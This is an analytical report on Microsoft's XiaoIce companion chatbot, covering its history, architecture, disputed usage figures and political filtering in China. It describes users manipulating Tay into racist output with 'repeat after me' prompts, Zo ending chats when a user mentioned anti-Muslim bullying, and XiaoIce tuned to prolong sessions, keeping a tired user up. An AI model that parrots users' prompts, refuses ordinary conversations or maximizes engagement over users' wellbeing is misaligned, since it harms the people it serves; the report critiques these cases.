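# XiaoIce: Microsoft's companion chatbot in China

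## Launch in China and the sister bots abroad, 2014–2018

XiaoIce is a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China on 29 May 2014. Its Chinese name, Xiaobing, means "Little Ice" and puns on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to Shum, He and Li (2018) in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, a social chatbot need not answer every question, but it should be a virtual companion and form an emotional connection with the user. It succeeds when the person keeps talking, whereas Siri and Alexa work best in short exchanges. Microsoft ran XiaoIce for six years and took it, mostly under other names, to Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia. In 2020 Microsoft moved the business into a separate company, as Caixin reported in *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020).

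People met the bot on Chinese social networks. *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (Ng, 2015) describes WeChat, owned by the internet company Tencent, as a messaging app with a blogging platform. QQ is Tencent's older messaging service. Weibo, run by Sina, is a public microblog like Twitter, so strangers can read anything a bot writes there.

### Talk first, usefulness later

A small team of Bing researchers in China built the first version over a few weeks in the spring of 2014, according to Microsoft's *Meet XiaoIce, Cortana’s Little Sister* (2014). They worked at the company's Search Technology Center Asia in Beijing, where Li Di was senior product manager. Their senior sponsor was Harry Shum, who by 2018 was Microsoft's executive vice president for AI and research. Shum and Li also co-wrote both long technical papers on XiaoIce, so the fullest accounts of the bot come from the people who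 ran it.

In *Much more than a chatbot*, a feature on Microsoft's own news site, Li told Spencer (2018) that the team chose to build emotional intelligence (EQ) first and the more practical kind (IQ) later. It threw away data from users who wanted facts or gave commands, and kept whatever would help build a personality. Some users disliked this, but many others stayed and began to treat the bot as a friend.

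Evidence from 2014 complicates Li's account that Microsoft deliberately postponed making the bot useful. The dialogue Microsoft showcased that September opened with a user asking whether it would rain. Eric Jing, the head developer, told Gao (2014), in *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*, that Microsoft wanted to enter mobile search by delivering Bing results through WeChat to phones that had no Bing installed. Bing's share of the Chinese search market in April 2014 was 0.9 percent. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, gave another reason in Vanian (2016), *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, saying the company wanted to learn the "semantics and intent of what people mean". These motives are compatible, since a companion that people talk to every day is a good place to put a search engine. But Li's account dates from 2018, when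 the bot was already famous, and some of it may be hindsight.

### Three days on WeChat

Users added XiaoIce to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours of its launch, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020). Yongdong Wang, who oversaw the team at Microsoft, described the figure as 1.5 million "invitations" in *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (Nautilus, 2016). In both accounts, the figure refers to groups, not people, and comes from Microsoft. The company had also helped the bot spread by giving it 100,000 WeChat accounts, all with the same name and picture, as the South China Morning Post reported in *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*.

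XiaoIce's first run on WeChat lasted little more than those 72 hours. On Sunday 1 June, Tencent deleted almost all the bot's accounts. (Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun?* (2014) puts the removal six days after the launch, but the newspaper reports from that week agree on the Sunday.) Tencent accused Microsoft of prompting users to bring the bot into group chats and of creating spam accounts in bulk. It also claimed that the bot automatically collected birthdays, phone numbers and addresses. Microsoft denied the accusations and called the removal the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl".

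The spam charge is easy to believe, given 100,000 identical accounts, but the privacy charge is harder to judge because the press reports gave no evidence for Tencent's accusation. Microsoft's assurances are also questionable. In *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing* (Wang, 2014), Li said that the system wiped dialogues and private information immediately. The next summer, Yao Baogang, the program's manager, told The New York Times, "We don't keep any of the data" (*For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program*, 2015), although the company admitted to keeping some general information, such as a user's mood, for a limited time. Then in January 2016, Yongdong Wang wrote in Nautilus that 26 percent of the data in the core chat software came from the bot's own conversations with people. Microsoft can hardly have deleted those conversations, though it may well have removed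 the names.

Microsoft announced an exclusive partnership with WeChat at the launch, but Tencent replied that it had nothing to do with the bot. Tencent's real motive may have been to protect its business, since Jing planned to bring a rival's search results into its app, but this is a guess.

Microsoft had XiaoIce running again on Weibo by late June, and 400,000 people followed it there within two days. Other platforms came next, and WeChat later took the bot back. The bot answered anyone who tagged it on Weibo, under anyone's post. Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the software company 360, complained that flirtatious nonsense was flooding the comments, and people responded by tagging XiaoIce under his complaint. Global Voices found that the bot had written about a third of the more than 64,000 comments there. Microsoft had already announced three rules to contain it: it would talk only to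 friends or followers, only where someone tagged it, and no faster or better than a human. The rules had little effect because people kept tagging it.

### How the bot became a teenage girl

XiaoIce's persona was a teenage girl from the start, but her age varied. She was 16 in reports from 2014, 17 in reports from 2016, and 19 in Shum and colleagues' paper. According to Spencer, the team raised her age from 16 to 18 when the bot began to take on "jobs", and fans then voted to keep it at 18.

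Zhou and colleagues describe a more systematic way of choosing the persona for WeChat in China. The team collected the conversations of millions of users and labelled each user "desired" or not, according to whether their messages contained swearing, bullying and the like. Most of the desired users were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

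The reasoning has gaps. Labelling of this kind identifies people who talk politely, not the people users would like to talk to or the sort of companion that would be good for them. "Majority" also means little without a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. If young women made up two-thirds of the sample, they would be the majority of almost any large group drawn from it, polite or rude. The paper also doesn't give a date for the analysis. Microsoft launched XiaoIce with the persona of a 16-year-old girl in 2014, and the data may have refined a character that the team had already picked.

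At the launch, XiaoIce's developers admitted to China Daily that the bot could be too talkative and too cynical, because it had learned its language online, where explicit sexual expressions are common. When a Weibo user asked it about the founder of Tencent, it answered with a well-known obscene pun.

### What 660 million users means

Zhou and colleagues report more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, and a rise in active users from 500 million to 660 million with the sixth version of the bot, released by July 2018. The 660 million figure became the standard measure of XiaoIce's size, but the paper defines "active users" in a parenthesis as "subscribed users". By that definition, someone who followed the account in 2015 and never used it again would still count as an active user in 2018.

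Microsoft is the source of every total in circulation, and the totals do not count the same thing:

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | 20 million | registered users | The New York Times, from Microsoft |
| March 2016 | 40 million, of whom 15 million chat with the bot | Weibo followers | Vanian |
| January 2018 | over 100 million | unique users worldwide | Shum and colleagues |
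| July 2018 | 660 million | "active", meaning subscribed, users | Zhou and colleagues |

The last two rows are six months apart, and the two papers behind them share two authors. Growth cannot explain the gap, because the rise that Zhou and colleagues credit to that version started from 500 million. The most likely explanation is that one figure counts people and the other adds up subscriptions across more than 40 platforms, so a person who follows XiaoIce on both Weibo and WeChat is counted twice. The larger total might also include some of the 60,000 outside accounts, such as shops' customer-service bots, that ran on XiaoIce's software. Microsoft does not seem to have explained the difference. Spencer gives both numbers in one article, 660 million "online users" at the top and Shum's "100 million friends" at the bottom, without commenting on the discrepancy.

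The word "conversations" is ambiguous too. Shum and colleagues report 30 billion conversation *turns*, but in Spencer's article Shum calls them 30 billion conversations. The figure of 10 billion from August 2015 therefore probably counts single exchanges as well. Soon afterwards, Microsoft was claiming an average of 23 exchanges per session. At that rate, 10 billion exchanges would make about 435 million sessions, or about 22 for each of the 20 million registered users. That is still a lot, but it is more believable than 500 full conversations per user.

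No outside body seems to have counted XiaoIce's daily or monthly users. The closest figure to a rate of use comes from Microsoft itself, which said in September 2014 that the average person who added the bot talked to it more than 60 times a month. In Vanian's Weibo figures, which separate followers from people who talked to the bot, fewer than four in ten talked to it.

The bot was also known to people who never chatted with it. It gave the weather on Dragon TV, a Shanghai channel, hosted television and radio programs, and released songs in a synthetic voice. According to Shum and colleagues, literary and newspaper editors accepted more than 70 of its poems, which the team had submitted without revealing the author. A book of its poems came out on 15 May 2017. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly date it to May 2018, but the earlier paper by Shum and colleagues gives the 2017 date and cites the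 same bookseller's listing.

### Rinna, Tay and Zo

Microsoft launched the first sister bot, Rinna, in Japan on 31 July 2015. Rinna was another schoolgirl character, on the messaging app LINE, and had more than 1.26 million friends there within a month. It also shows how Microsoft hoped to earn money from companionship. In a dialogue that Shum and colleagues print, a user says only that they are hungry. Rinna suggests cookies, names a favorite, praises its coconut flavor, and then tells the user to say "please give me a coupon". The coupon came from a grocery store. Rinna brought up the product, but Shum and colleagues present this as restraint, with the bot waiting until the user's intention was clear before it offered anything. They say that the coupons led to purchases far more often than those from ordinary advertising, but give no number.

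Microsoft released Tay, the American version of XiaoIce, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a 19-year-old girl. Users taught it racist and sexist material, some of it by telling the bot to repeat after them, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours and about 96,000 tweets. Within days, Language Log's *AI for youth* contrasted XiaoIce's success with Tay's failure.

In December 2016 Microsoft tried again with Zo, which it programmed to avoid politics and religion. In 2017 Zo nonetheless told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. It also avoided these topics too broadly. In 2018 a writer for Quartz found that it would end a chat when a user merely mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019. The company had also launched Ruuh in India and a bot in Indonesia, also called Rinna, in 2017.

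The record partly explains why XiaoIce lasted when Tay did not. Tay would repeat whatever a stranger told it to, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited this kind of weakness. Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce's team had carefully cleaned its databases and kept handwritten replies ready for improper messages. Their account dates from 2020, however, and does not establish how clean the data was in 2014, when the bot was swearing on Weibo. Both bots also learned from their users, so that alone does not explain the difference. By the time Tay launched, a quarter of XiaoIce's chat data came from its own users.

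The other explanations are conjecture. Chinese platforms police what people post, so XiaoIce may have encountered less offensive material than Tay did, and fewer users may have been willing to send it any. It may also have had a political filter from its first weeks. When the Global Voices writer asked it in June 2014 to name China's recent leaders or its Nobel Peace Prize laureate, it said it didn't know. That single exchange isn't enough to tell whether a filter blocked the answers or the bot simply had none. Nobody has tested any of these explanations by giving both systems to the same users.

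Microsoft's persistence also mattered. XiaoIce lost access to WeChat after three days and to QQ in 2017, and both times the company kept it running elsewhere. Microsoft brought Tay back only once, by accident, a week after withdrawing it, and took it down again within hours. By then XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo, which gave Microsoft a good reason to tolerate its mistakes.

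## How XiaoIce chose its replies and how Microsoft measured them

When Microsoft released the sixth generation of XiaoIce in July 2018, it had four years of the bot's conversations on file, and most of the bot's replies came from them. Zhou and colleagues describe this version in detail. The design predates today's large language models, which write each reply from scratch. XiaoIce, built by a Bing team, worked more like a search engine. It looked up replies that had followed similar messages before, added candidates from two other sources, and picked one.

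Microsoft built XiaoIce from separate modules instead of training a single network to do everything, because single-network chatbots of that period gave plausible answers without checking them. If someone asked about tomorrow's weather, such a chatbot might say "sunny", whereas XiaoIce passed the question to a weather module that looked up the forecast.

### From a message to a dialogue state

Zhou and colleagues quote a conversation with a man who is nervous because his company wants him to be lead singer in a competition. XiaoIce replies that its idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is a lead singer too. The man isn't interested and soon says he is going to bed. XiaoIce says it will see its idol in its dreams, and he replies, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

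That message went first to the empathetic computing module, which labels the user's topic, intent, emotion and opinion and sets the tone of the reply. The module began by rewriting the message, Q, into a version that makes sense on its own, Qc. This message already named Ashin and needed little change, but the man's next few messages depended on earlier ones. When he wrote that he neither liked nor disliked "him", the module replaced "him" with "Ashin". When he answered "Okay" to the offer of a song, it expanded this to "Okay, send *The Time Machine*", because a search for replies to "Okay" would have found nothing useful.

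Next, a set of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) described the user in a list of labels, the query empathy vector eQ. They chose among 11 intents and five emotions, and marked his opinion of the topic as positive, negative or neutral. His stored profile supplied his age, job and interests. The module then drew up a second list, the response empathy vector eR, describing the reply it wanted. For the Ashin question, Zhou and colleagues give these values, among others:

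| Label | eQ (the user) | eR (the intended reply) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | music, Ashin | music, Ashin |
| Intent | request | inform |
| Emotion | sad and nervous, then neutral | happy |
| Opinion | neutral | positive |
| Age and gender | 25, male | 18, female |
| Occupation | salesman | AI chatbot |
| Personality | quiet, serious | reliable, sympathetic, affectionate |

The lower half of eR is XiaoIce's fixed persona. XiaoIce derives the upper half from eQ using what Zhou and colleagues call heuristics, or rules of thumb. At this stage, the "empathy" in the paper's title is therefore a short list of labels and some rules for responding to them.

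Together with C, the conversation so far, these items make up the dialogue state:

s = (Qc, C, eQ, eR)

The dialogue policy used this state to send the message either to Core Chat, which produced and ranked candidate replies in ordinary conversation, or to one of 230 skills, such as reporting the weather, writing a poem or playing a song. Text went to Core Chat unless something in it triggered a skill. If several skills qualified at once, the policy chose one based on its confidence in each and preset priorities, and it generally let a running skill finish. The Ashin question went to the part of Core Chat that specialized in music.

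### Where the candidate replies came from

Core Chat's main source was a database of messages paired with replies. The team collected some pairs from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch, it added XiaoIce's own conversations, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. Filters kept only replies that suited the persona, and removed personal information and improper content. For each Qc, the system retrieved up to 400 replies to similar messages, which it found by keyword and meaning.

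Zhou and colleagues report that 70 percent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Yongdong Wang's 2016 figure of 26 percent was a share of stored data, not of replies sent. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the reply in a stored pair was always XiaoIce's or could be a user's. If it could be a user's, XiaoIce sometimes comforted one person with another person's words. Either way, XiaoIce could reuse a line for years once it got past the filters.

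Retrieval works badly for subjects that few people have discussed. The second source, a neural response generator, could attempt any subject because it composed its replies word by word. It used recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time while updating a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarizes the sentence so far. One network encoded Qc, and another wrote the reply. To fit the reply to both speakers, the system first blended the two empathy vectors:

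v = σ(WQᵀeQ + WRᵀeR)

WQ and WR are tables of weights that the system learned in training, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes each result into the range between 0 and 1. The network then mixed v in again at every word. With hₜ for the hidden state at word t and xₜ for the vector that represents the current word, the calculation was:

uₜ = σ(Wuᵀ[hₜ₋₁; xₜ; v])

zₜ = σ(Wzᵀ[hₜ₋₁; xₜ; v])

lₜ = tanh(Wlᵀ[zₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁; xₜ; v])

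hₜ = (1 − uₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ ∘ lₜ

Here ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network proposes a new state lₜ. zₜ controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal, and uₜ controls how much of the proposal replaces the old state. Because v appears in the first three lines, the persona and the user's mood affect the last word of a reply as directly as the first. Networks without such a signal often gave contradictory answers. The generator produced up to 20 candidates per message. One candidate for the Ashin question was "why not?", and the reply XiaoIce sent begins with those words.

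The third source was a database of single sentences from public lectures and quotations in the news. Searching it with the user's own words tends to return sentences that merely repeat them, so the system first widened the search with a knowledge graph, a network of linked topics. The team took the links from Satori, Microsoft's general knowledge graph, and kept only those between topics that people often mention in the same conversation. If a user asked about Beijing, the system would also search for the Great Wall at Badaling and Beijing snacks, and retrieve up to 400 sentences. These were worse on average than the replies from the paired database, but they covered more subjects, and they were longer and had more content than the neural generator's replies.

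### Picking one reply

A ranker then scored each candidate on how well it fitted the latest message and the conversation as a whole. The second measure helps when the latest message is only "OK". For a reply from the paired database, the ranker also compared the user's message with the one that had originally prompted the reply. To check the tone, the system ran each candidate through the empathetic computing module, as if a user had typed it, and compared the resulting labels with eR.

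Microsoft trained the ranker on 50,000 dialogues in which people had graded replies from 0 to 2. A 0 meant that the reply was irrelevant or unempathetic and likely to end the conversation, a 1 that it was acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going, and a 2 that it would delight the user and drive the conversation forward. Replies were therefore graded higher if they seemed likely to prolong the chat, which makes some of the printed examples look odd. For a user with a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" gets a 1 and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2, though most people would want a friend to ask about the stomach first.

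XiaoIce chose its reply at random from the candidates that scored above a set threshold, so the same message could get different replies.

When XiaoIce had no valid candidate, it sent an editorial response, a reply that people had written in advance. This happened when the database held no match, a model failed or ran out of time, or the user's message contained something improper. The team avoided "I don't know" and preferred lines like "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", which invited the user to keep talking. Because XiaoIce used these responses for both missing answers and forbidden subjects, a user who got an evasive reply about politics or any other topic could not tell which was the cause.

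An editorial response was also a cue for Topic Manager, the part of the system that decided when to change the subject. Other cues were replies that added nothing new and bland user messages, such as "I see" or "go on". Topic Manager picked new topics that were fresh, popular, related to the conversation and suited to the user's interests.

### A decision process on paper

Zhou and colleagues describe XiaoIce's decisions as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices in sequence. At each turn, the chatbot observes the current state and chooses an action using a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. It then receives a reward that depends on how the user responds. A top-level policy picks a skill, which may run for several turns, and the skill's own policy picks each reply. The best policy earns the highest expected reward. For XiaoIce, the reward was conversation-turns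 per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges between user and bot in one session.

Microsoft did not build a machine that taught itself to keep people talking, although this description, taken literally, implies one. The top-level policy was a set of triggers, some of them trained classifiers and others keyword rules. Developers wrote the policies of most skills by hand. The neural generator learned to imitate the replies in its training data and the ranker learned to imitate human graders, so neither learned from the length of sessions. The skill that commented on users' pictures came closer to learning what kept people talking, because the team graded its training examples by how often users had followed up on a comment. Zhou and colleagues concede that the value of a unified framework "remains to be proved". They add that training the parts together would require a model of what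 people get out of conversation, which they did not have.

The reward instead affected XiaoIce through its developers' decisions. They ran A/B tests, which give a change to some users and withhold it from others, and compared the groups on CPS and the number of active users (NAU). If a team keeps the changes that raise a number and drops the rest, it is optimizing for that number, even if no algorithm does so automatically. Individual skills were too small to move CPS, so the team tracked how often people used each one, and retired some. Microsoft released nearly one new skill a week for four years.

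### What the component tests found

To compare sources of replies, three judges graded the output of three systems on the 0–2 scale. All three used the same ranker. (The test set had 4,000 dialogue sessions according to the paper's text, and 5,000 according to its table.)

| System | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from paired conversations | 35.0% | 42.9% | 22.1% | 0.87 |
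| Neural generator | 66.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% | 0.40 |
| Hybrid of the two | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% | 1.09 |

The hybrid's mean rating is 0 × 0.231 + 1 × 0.446 + 2 × 0.323 = 1.09. The neural generator was poor on its own, with two-thirds of its replies rated 0. It still improved the hybrid, because the ranker could use the generator's candidates where retrieval had found nothing good and ignore them elsewhere.

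Evidence from outside Microsoft also suggests that chatbots still relied heavily on old methods in 2018. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports on the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational bots built by university teams. One team measured how much each of its bot's modules contributed to users' ratings and found that removing ELIZA, a rule-based module, changed the ratings most.

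Graders gave a 0 to 23 percent of even the hybrid's replies. If each of those replies had ended the conversation, sessions would have averaged just over four exchanges (1 ÷ 0.231), far below the CPS that Microsoft reports. Either the live system was much better than the one in the test, or users tolerated many bad replies. The second seems more likely, which suggests that the graders were not very good at predicting when people would leave.

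The evidence for feeding a persona into the network is weaker. It comes from a pilot study of an earlier English-language model, which used scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Information about who was speaking to whom improved the model's results slightly. Its perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) fell from 27.3 to 25.0, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the lines in the script, rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent.

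Among real users, Topic Manager raised the CPS of Core Chat by 0.5 over a month. The neural generator and the single-sentence database together added another 0.5 in two weeks. Picture commenting doubled CPS in conversations that contained images.

The empathetic computing module, tested on Weibo, made no significant difference to CPS. Zhou and colleagues defend it with the other metric, NAU, which rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. But an A/B test compares two groups, and they give a figure for only one. Without the other, the rise could have come from publicity, another new feature, or Microsoft moving more users into the test. The starting figure is also puzzling because it is far below the following XiaoIce already had on Weibo in 2016. It must either cover only part of that audience or use a stricter count than the paper's usual one of subscribers. The module may well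 have helped, but the published numbers aren't enough to show whether it did. If it drew in millions of newcomers, even holding CPS steady would be an achievement, since new users probably chat less.

The change in CPS over time raises a similar doubt about the newer components. Zhou and colleagues give an average of 5 for the first generation in May 2014, 7 that July, 19 in August 2015 and 23 in August 2016, where it remained in 2017 and 2018. XiaoIce therefore reached its highest score a year before Microsoft added the neural generator and two years before it released the empathetic computing module. Zhou and colleagues argue that the later features kept CPS at 23 while new task skills, which are designed to finish quickly, were lowering it. This is plausible, but they report no test that separates the two effects.

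### Twenty-three turns per session

The paper's main result is that XiaoIce has a CPS of 23, compared with 14.6 for the Alexa Prize bots and 9 for conversations between humans. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of the field, lists 23 as one of the highest figures reported for any chatbot.

The human figure is the weakest part of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to "our user study" but don't describe the participants, the platform or the rule for deciding when a conversation was over. That rule matters a great deal in messaging, because two friends who exchange ten messages at lunch and ten more in the evening could be counted as having one session of 20 or two sessions of 10. For XiaoIce, Zhou and colleagues mention a 30-minute timeout, yet they also list single conversations that lasted more than a day, so the timeout cannot have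 applied throughout. People also often stop talking because they have settled what they wanted to, and nine turns may be enough to arrange dinner.

The Alexa figure is better documented and was measured under different conditions. Khatri and colleagues report that people said "Alexa, let's chat" and Amazon connected them to one of eight anonymous bots. They spoke aloud, and the median conversation lasted 2 minutes and 18 seconds. XiaoIce's users mostly typed, and had usually chosen to talk to XiaoIce. Those who liked it enough to return every day also contributed more sessions to the average, whereas Alexa users could not pick a favorite bot.

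Games are another difference. In 2017 some Alexa teams added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations, and the number of turns jumped. Amazon told them to remove the games and banned the technique in 2018, the year of the 14.6 figure. XiaoIce's skills included tongue twisters and counting sheep. Zhou and colleagues don't count the turns from such skills separately, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from them.

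Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a bot could raise CPS with empty replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" But they average CPS over millions of users and typically one to six months, and they argue that people would soon stop coming back to such a bot, which would lower both CPS and NAU.

This answers part of the objection, because a long average does smooth out novelty and short-lived tricks. But people who leave drop out of the average. Suppose two people try the bot, and one exchanges 40 turns a day with it while the other exchanges 6. On the first day CPS is 23. If the second person never returns, CPS over the month comes to about 39, even though the bot has lost half its users. NAU should reflect the loss, but it may not if it counts subscribers. According to the 2022 survey, turns per session is usually treated as a sign of short-term engagement in information systems,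 and sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. Microsoft could presumably have computed sessions per user from the same logs, and it would have been a better test of whether people kept coming back.

None of these metrics measures whether the conversations did people any good. Shum and colleagues list the CPS they expect from different kinds of system: 1 for a web search, up to 3 for a personal assistant, and 10 or more for a social chatbot. A long session with a search engine means that it has failed, so a high CPS needs a separate argument to count as success for a companion. Shum and colleagues argue that users reported a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging, but they give no survey or figures to support this. The team's 30-minute timeout, which Zhou and colleagues say was for users' health, suggests that the team did not think more turns were always better.

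Longer conversations are also not always more satisfying. Khatri and colleagues found that Alexa bots that changed topics quickly got lower ratings, while Topic Manager lengthened XiaoIce's conversations by half a turn by changing the subject when people lost interest. Its preference for related topics may have made the changes less annoying. Zhou and colleagues illustrate its success with the conversation about Ashin. The man had said he was bored and was going to bed, but the bot kept him talking by offering him a song, which he called touching and saved. A few turns earlier, the bot had told him that a good sleep would help him relax, yet the extra turns that kept him up counted toward its CPS.

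## Political filtering and removals from Chinese platforms, 2016–2021

XiaoIce used replies written by people to hide gaps in its knowledge, but by 2016 users had noticed that it always seemed to evade certain subjects. Su Yutong, a Chinese dissident living in Germany, asked the bot about several banned topics and posted the results on Twitter. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, reported on the evasions that November, and CNNMoney then ran its own test. According to CNN's *Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016), the bot answered a question about the Dalai Lama with "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" It also dodged questions about the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, President Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, who had just won the US election. When a message contained the words "topple the Communist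 Party", it replied, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab."

Microsoft refused to comment to CNN, but on 28 November a spokesperson told Fortune, "we have implemented filtering on a range of topics" (Lui 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Microsoft said it aimed to give everyone who chatted with XiaoIce the best experience. It did not name the filtered topics or say whether they included politics.

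The answers leave little doubt that the filtering was political. XiaoIce was also evasive about "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname Xi got after queuing for pork buns in front of cameras. A companion bot should be able to chat about buns, so its evasiveness suggests that someone had blocked the phrase. The Trump answer, "I don't want to talk about it", is weaker evidence. Microsoft may have blocked politicians' names in general, or the bot may have sent a stock reply because it had nothing better. CNN did not report a set of harmless questions for comparison, which would have helped.

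Patrick Poon, a researcher at Amnesty International, told CNN that foreign companies legitimize what the Chinese government does when they censor in this way. Microsoft's appeal to users' experience does not address his criticism, because a filter makes the experience worse for a user who wants to know about Tiananmen, especially when the company won't describe the filter.

### Two bots on QQ

In March 2017 Tencent added two chatbots to QQ. One was a version of XiaoIce that appeared as a little girl, and the other was BabyQ, a penguin from the Beijing company Turing Robot. People could ask them about the weather or their horoscopes. In April the official China News Service reported that the bots were popular but could be "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", according to BBC Monitoring's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017).

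By the start of August, users were sharing screenshots of the bots' political answers. BabyQ said "No" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. When another user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", it asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long. XiaoIce gave a milder answer, telling a user that its "China dream" was to go to America, a play on Xi's slogan for national revival. In *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party*, Oppenheim (2017) also quotes a harsher XiaoIce answer from social media: "The Chinese dream is a daydream and a nightmare".

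On Wednesday 2 August, some people could still reach XiaoIce on QQ. Oppenheim reports that it answered questions about patriotism with "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest".

On 3 August 2017, the news portal Sina reported that both bots were suspended for an unknown period, according to *Naughty chatbots and China’s smoke-filled room* (Goldkorn, 2017). The Financial Times covered the story the same day (Darrow, 2017, *Uh Oh*). XiaoIce's QQ page carried the message "The service is under maintenance", according to Liu's *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* in the South China Morning Post's This Week in Asia section.

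Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017) carried Tencent's confirmation on Friday 4 August. A spokeswoman said that "independent third party companies" provided the service and that both bots were offline "to undergo adjustments", but gave no reason. Her description somewhat distanced Tencent from BabyQ, which Tencent had helped to develop, according to Liu. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters. Turing Robot told This Week in Asia that it didn't know about the removal, and declined to comment to Oppenheim.

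The screenshots are the only evidence of what the bots said, and Reuters could not verify BabyQ's remark about corruption. Users could have faked them or cropped out earlier messages in which they coached the bot. But at least some of the exchanges were probably real, because Tencent did not call the screenshots fake and would have had little reason to adjust the two bots if they had said nothing wrong.

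No order from the authorities has come to light. Liu wrote that it was unclear whether Tencent had acted on one, and China's internet regulator did not answer Reuters. The lack of a known order means little, however, because the government makes companies police their own platforms and can fine them or shut them down if they fail, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The Communist Party was also preparing for its congress that autumn, so Tencent had good reason to act before anyone asked. Tencent may have had a commercial motive for removing XiaoIce from WeChat in 2014, but such a motive fits this case badly because Tencent also took down its own penguin chatbot.

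### Did anyone re-educate the bots?

Reuters tested both bots on the Friday. On Turing Robot's website, BabyQ answered repeated questions about the Party with "How about we change the topic", and Reuters concluded that it appeared to have undergone "re-education". XiaoIce was still running on WeChat and was equally evasive.

For XiaoIce, at least, the answers from before and after the removal don't show a change:

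| Date | Where | Subject | XiaoIce's reply | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | not stated | Trump | "I don't want to talk about it" | Lui |
| By early August 2017 | QQ | the China dream | to go to America | Reuters, from a screenshot |
| 2 August 2017 | QQ | patriotism | "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest" | Oppenheim |
| 4 August 2017 | WeChat | Chinese politics | "too young to understand" | Reuters |
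| 4 August 2017 | WeChat | Taiwan | "What are your dark intentions?" | Reuters |

XiaoIce was already avoiding political questions nine months before the scandal, and was still avoiding them on QQ the day before the news broke. The WeChat version that Reuters tested may never have answered them. Nobody put the same questions to the same version before and after the scandal, so there is no direct comparison to show whether Microsoft changed the bot.

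The same doubt applies to BabyQ. A Turing representative told This Week in Asia that the company had censored political questions since it first launched chatbots, using a database of more than 100,000 sensitive words. "The government didn't tell us to do so, but we have our concerns," he said. If he is right, it is odd that BabyQ gave a plain "No" to a question containing "Communist Party", which any such list would surely include. The version on QQ may have run without Turing's list. BBC Monitoring cites reports in non-state media that nobody had programmed the QQ bots to handle awkward political questions.

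XiaoIce later returned to QQ. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, published in December 2020, mentions the return but gives no date.

### How a bot comes to dream of America

Microsoft never explained the America answer, but the bot may have repeated it from an old conversation. At its launch it drew on 15 million pieces of real online conversation, according to Global Voices. These could have included a forum exchange in which one person asked what another's China dream was, and the other joked that it was to move to America. Microsoft's cleaning filters probably would not have removed that exchange, since wanting to go to America is neither obscene nor, on its face, political.

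When a QQ user asked the same question, the search would have found a near-perfect match, and the ranker would have given a cheeky joke a high score. The random choice among high-scoring candidates would explain why another user got the line about a daydream and a nightmare. This is all inference and assumes that the 2017 version worked much like the one Microsoft documented in 2018. BabyQ's retort about corruption also reads like a line from an online argument, though much less is known about how that bot worked.

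Some commentators at the time credited the bots with opinions. In Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur in Shenzhen, suggested that the answers came from data outside the government's control and from people who had chatted with the bot, which is plausible. He also thought that a bot talking to a million people would draw its own conclusions and arrive at something like universal values, but XiaoIce had no way to do that. A Beijing developer also went too far when he told This Week in Asia that whatever chatbots say "reflects what we truly think", because a reply can come from one sarcastic person, however many others would have answered differently.

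### What a keyword list can and cannot catch

Chinese platforms generally censor with keyword lists, as ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* describes. Software scans each post and acts on any that contains a listed word. As of 2022, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, also left terms that the Chinese government considered sensitive out of its search suggestions, even for users in the United States and Canada.

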